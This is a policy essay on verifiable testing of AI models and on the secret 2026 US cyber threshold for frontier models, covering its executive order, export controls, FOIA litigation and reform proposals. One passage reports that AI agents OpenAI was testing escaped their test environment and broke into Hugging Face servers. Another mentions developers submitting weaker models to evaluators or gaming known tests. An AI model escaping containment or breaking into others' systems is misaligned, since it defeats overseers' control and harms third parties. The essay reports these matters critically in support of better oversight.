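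The same approach could work for an AI threshold. The board would publish a hash of its secret tasks, marking rule and pass mark, and the developer would publish a hash of its model. An evaluator with access to both the test and the model would run the test and publish a proof that the hashed model scored above or below the hashed pass mark on the hashed tasks. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the tasks or the model. If the board tested several developers, people could also check that it had used the same test for all of them, which would answer a company's suspicion that officials had secretly given a rival an easier one.

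South, Camuto and colleagues demonstrated part of this in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (2024) by producing proofs that a model with secret internals had achieved a stated score on public test data. Such proofs have been hard to produce for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a language model and then prove that a particular answer came from it. This would also let outsiders check that the model a company sells is the one it submitted for testing, since a developer could otherwise submit a weaker version.

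The proofs are still expensive. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times as much computation as running the model. If cost rises in proportion, proving a typical $168 run on the British institute's hardest cyber range would cost roughly $12,000 to $16,000. A government could afford that for a final test, but probably not for every trial run. The estimate leaves out the simulated network, whose behaviour would need its own proof.

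Proofs like these work only for calculations. If a human expert marks the answers, a proof can show that the evaluators added up the marks correctly, but not that the expert marked fairly. It also can't show that the evaluators tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do.

### Missing evidence and bad judgment

No seal or proof can show that the record was complete. The Iraq estimate included a claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence had questioned. The only American intelligence officer to have met him before the war had doubts about him, but those doubts weren't in the estimate. A hash could have shown that the estimate's text was unchanged, but not that its most important caveat was missing. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

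Cleared reviewers and legislators can ask what other evidence exists, but they often depend on officials to tell them. For automated tests, a board can reduce this dependence by having the testing system publish a numbered hash at the start of every run. If evaluators then ran a test twenty times and reported only the three results that suited them, the hashes would show that seventeen runs were missing. Evaluators could still run tests on a different machine, and informal conversations would go unrecorded. Similarly, CIRG urged AI companies to share what they had tried in attacking encryption, which systems had held up, and how much effort they had put into each.

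A complete record can still support a bad decision. A proof might establish that a model scored 31% on a secret test with a pass mark of 30%, but whether real danger starts at 30% is a matter of judgment. People, preferably ones who disagree, have to argue about it. Access to the full file doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal report and still weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

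The Senate committee was able to find the errors in the Iraq estimate because the agencies had kept the raw intelligence reports and it could go back to them. Its inquiry took about a year and more than 200 interviews. A threshold board should keep its raw test logs, even after it has written and sealed its account of what they show, so that reviewers can check the account against them.

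## The classified United States threshold for frontier AI models

In the summer of 2026 the United States set a secret threshold for AI models and, as far as the public knows, adopted none of these checks. When a model crosses the threshold, the government asks to examine it before release. Some of the evidence behind the threshold probably has to stay secret. But officials have also withheld the review procedure, its legal basis and the names of the companies that get early access.

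### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) two months after Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to create a threshold for AI models and a procedure for those that cross it.

The threshold is the level of cyber ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials determine that level through a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests. The decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

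Under a "voluntary framework", developers can ask the government whether a model they are building meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they send the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. A power company, for example, could then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its systems before hackers had a similar one.

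Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The order also includes a clause, standard in executive orders, under which it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. It cites no statute as its basis. Just Security argued that a compulsory scheme would need a statutory basis, and that the courts would quickly stop officials who tried to run a scheme without one. A voluntary scheme needs less authority, because officials are free to ask companies to cooperate.

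The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join or if officials define covered models too narrowly. It also warned that gathering sensitive model details in government systems would make those systems a target for hackers.

### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

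On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. Its export-control bureau told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the publicly released version of Mythos. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. The company cut off all users, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality in that time.

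Commerce sent its instructions in a confidential letter, which Bloomberg published four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the reasons Commerce gave. One was a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a rule against supplying military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China. But Commerce barred foreigners of every nationality, and it didn't explain how the models would help any country's military intelligence. *State Farm* requires an agency to connect the facts to its choice, and Commerce didn't do so in the letter.

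It's also unclear whether Commerce had the power. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. But Fable's users see only its answers, not its code or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Commerce could reply that foreign companies can use large numbers of answers to train a copy. The Harvard essay finds that argument a stretch. The rules don't treat providing ready-to-run software as a release, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out the original code from it.

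The government first let a group of unnamed trusted partners back onto Mythos 5, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. On 26 June, OpenAI had also limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

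The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime that is voluntary "in name only". People who disagree with this left-leaning group on many other issues have described the scheme in similar terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, called it de facto involuntary licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used a similar phrase in comments to Semafor in August.

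The June controls did not strictly contradict the order's promise not to create licensing, although the Center also says they did. The promise covers only section 3 of the order, and Commerce was using export law, so the promise gives developers little protection. A company that has watched a rival lose two products in ninety minutes has good reason to agree to what officials ask.

### A framework for invited readers

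Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the framework with invited companies. AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as the participants who would learn the details.

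The White House decided not to publish the framework. The order makes the tests classified but not the framework, and it doesn't require the framework to be published. One official reportedly said that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". According to Semafor, officials also told companies that they planned a public event later that month to promote the framework.

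Outsiders know about the threshold mostly from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source (which excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download), has state-of-the-art capabilities, and poses national security risks. The sources saw no clear definition of the last two conditions. The classified threshold may supply one, but that doesn't help a company that hasn't seen it. Officials from several offices take part in the review. During it, the model stays in a high-security environment with a log of everyone who gains access, and only a few of the developer's employees are allowed to use the model.

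Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework. They ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that security might justify withholding some portions but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details published.

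### Sixty pages

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It said it wanted only the framework's text, its legal basis, the terms of participation and the participants' names, not the classified tests or the threshold. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that a late answer would be of little use because new models were already going through the review.

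The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that officials had to provide. They had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

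- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which included discussion with government lawyers about legal authority
- 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model

In the index, officials identified only one document as covering their legal authority, a draft from nine days before Trump signed the order. The earliest of the 28 messages dates from 25 June, so officials were approving partners about five weeks before they finished the framework for choosing them.

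Officials refused on four grounds. They said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of business information, and the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

The claim of business confidentiality is fairly strong for the partners' names, since officials say these came from customer lists companies submitted in confidence. The grounds for withholding the framework are weaker. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and in August an official described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or some passages may describe the secret threshold, but that wouldn't explain withholding all seven pages. The 2015 law mainly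 protects what companies tell the government, and the government wrote the framework.

The claim of privilege also has problems. Courts don't usually let agencies hide rules they apply by calling them internal deliberations. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it so widely that it was no longer a confidential communication with the president. Officials showed the AI framework to outside companies, which seems harder to reconcile with confidentiality.

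But winning would give Protect Democracy only documents that already exist. A court can't use the Freedom of Information Act to make the NSA director write down why the threshold is where it is.

### Rationale, evidence, objections and dissent

The government has published a general rationale. According to the order, advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations", and the United States wants to find weaknesses in its computer systems before attackers do. That explains why officials would want to see a powerful model early, but not why they chose one level of ability over another. The order's threshold also covers only cyber abilities, and officials haven't explained why. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't meet it.

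The United States government has published no evidence for the threshold. The tests themselves may well be too dangerous to release, especially if the NSA built them from its own methods of breaking into networks. But the British institute published results from its hardest cyber test without giving readers instructions for hacking.

OpenAI disclosed even more about a real attack that took place in July, when AI models it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on what had happened and why its safeguards failed. The same day, two outside groups published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts of what the AI agents did. Protect Democracy complains that nobody working on such failures can tell whether the government's review tests for them.

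Nobody outside the invited companies had a chance to object before officials finished the framework. Comments from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may have improved it, but the public can't see which changes they requested or received. People who depend on the threshold for protection, such as hospital managers, had no known part in the process. By Staszewski's standard, this exclusion is a serious failing, because the companies that commented share an interest in lighter rules and no opponent was there to respond.

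The public also can't see whether officials disagreed about the threshold. The NSA director decides alone, so there is no vote to publish, but the director must consult other officials, who could dissent. For example, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency might think the threshold is too high to protect hospitals. The director could at least publish whether the other officials agreed and whether any of them wanted the threshold higher or lower.

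The public knows who sets the threshold, which is part of what Lazar requires, but not what law gives the government power over the release of models or whether officials are following their own procedure.

### Why a court may never examine the reasons

A developer can't challenge the order itself under the Administrative Procedure Act, which doesn't bind the president. The NSA is an agency, but its decisions under the framework may have no legal consequences for a court to review, because the framework is voluntary. The order also gives no standard for choosing the threshold, and judges rarely review a national security decision when they have no legal standard to apply. If officials kept a model for 40 days instead of 30, the developer couldn't sue merely because they had broken the order.

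The June controls had legal consequences, since Anthropic needed a licence to keep serving foreign users. But Congress has exempted export controls of this kind from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its arbitrary-and-capricious review. The government might have lost an ordinary case because the letter gave such thin reasons, but a judge may have no power to strike down these controls on that ground alone.

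Someone could still argue that Commerce exceeded its authority under the export statute. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that giving people access to a model isn't an export, according to the Harvard essay. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide. Such claims are also hard to win when Congress has ruled out ordinary review, because the challenger must show that the agency clearly exceeded its powers.

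A developer might also bring constitutional claims. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors "advisory" notices about books it considered objectionable. The notices ordered nothing, but they mentioned possible prosecution, and police visits followed. A developer with evidence of a similar threat could argue that officials were censoring it through demands they called voluntary. The argument would work only if courts treated an AI model or its answers as protected speech, a question they haven't settled. A developer that officials singled out might also have a due process claim like the one in *Ralls*.

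Both claims require a developer willing to sue the government that will review its next model. Large companies may prefer to negotiate, so customers and nonprofits are more likely to sue, but their claims are weaker.

### Reasons for secrecy and reasons for suspicion

Officials have said little in public to defend the secrecy, but they have a reasonable case for some of it. Developers who knew the tests could game them. Foreign intelligence services could learn how well the NSA can measure an attack and perhaps what it can't detect. Hackers could use a list of trusted partners to identify which companies hold powerful models nobody else can get. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

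None of this applies to much of what Axios reported, such as the exclusion of open models or the logging of access, because foreign intelligence services can already read about them in the news.

The coalition's main economic argument is that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench them. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, confirms that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. This probably does limited harm to open-source developers, because the framework doesn't cover their models. It is worse for small closed-source developers, which can't tell whether their next model will need a month of review. Semafor reported that companies without a briefing might not volunteer at all, and then the government would miss the models it knew least about.

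Large developers also face disadvantages, including the delay and the risk of leaks. Their customers may gain the clearest advantage. If a bank gets a new model weeks before its competitors, it can fix its software, and perhaps do other things, sooner than they can.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. How much such mistakes matter depends on what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. A review of up to 30 days is a small burden if it catches a model that could shut down hospitals, so officials could sensibly set the threshold low and accept many false alarms. But if designation can lead to a ban, as developers may fear after June, a false alarm does far more harm and the threshold needs a better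 justification.

Critics also suspect favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee. It notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. There is no public evidence that officials have chosen partners for political reasons. They restricted OpenAI two weeks after Anthropic, which is some evidence that the June controls weren't simply revenge against the company they restricted first. Without disclosure, however, outsiders can't tell whether officials chose fairly.

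### Proposals for repair

One option is to add a public screening criterion to the classified tests. In May, before Trump signed the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended selecting developers for review instead of individual models. A system's capabilities depend on the tools and computing power around a model as well as the model itself. The government could, for instance, ask any developer whose spending on computation exceeds a published level to submit each major new model. It would then use the classified tests to determine which of those models were dangerous.

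A published criterion would let small developers know whether it covered them and let the public see whether any large developer was not taking part. It would reveal nothing about the tests, much as the nuclear regulator publishes the kinds of attack a plant must resist but not the number of attackers. Like any criterion based on computation, it could miss dangerous models from developers below the threshold, so the government would still have to accept voluntary submissions from them and review the criterion often.

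The Federation of American Scientists proposes independent assessors and suggests federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and staff who understand cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation concedes that another layer takes time and resources but thinks this is manageable.

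These centres could catch technical errors. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them, so they are more independent of the companies than of the government. They would be a poor check on favouritism and might hesitate to embarrass a sponsor. They would be more useful if they could publish their disagreements with the NSA, like any other cleared reviewer, and if the NSA sealed its record on the day it decided.

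The Federation's other proposal is easier to carry out. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would consult the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Publishing a criterion such as running a regional power grid would not help a hacker. A company that officials turned down could check whether it met the criteria, and a campaign committee plainly would not meet them. The government's argument about confidential customer lists applies only to names, so it does not justify keeping the criteria secret. Officials could publish the names once the models were generally available, except those of partners that showed publication would put them at risk.

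Only Congress can settle the question of legal authority. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The Center describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this proposal. The Congressional Research Service also mentions a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that covers transparency and security testing.

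A statute would give judges a standard to apply, and a time limit would make it harder for officials to make an emergency measure permanent. But Congress could also write the present secrecy into law, and members may not know what they would be approving, since the coalition was still asking in September for policymakers to have full access to the framework. A bill would also need to guarantee judicial review expressly. Otherwise officials could rely on the existing exemption for export controls, and after *Mullin v. Doe* one sentence barring review could prevent courts from reviewing most of the procedure.
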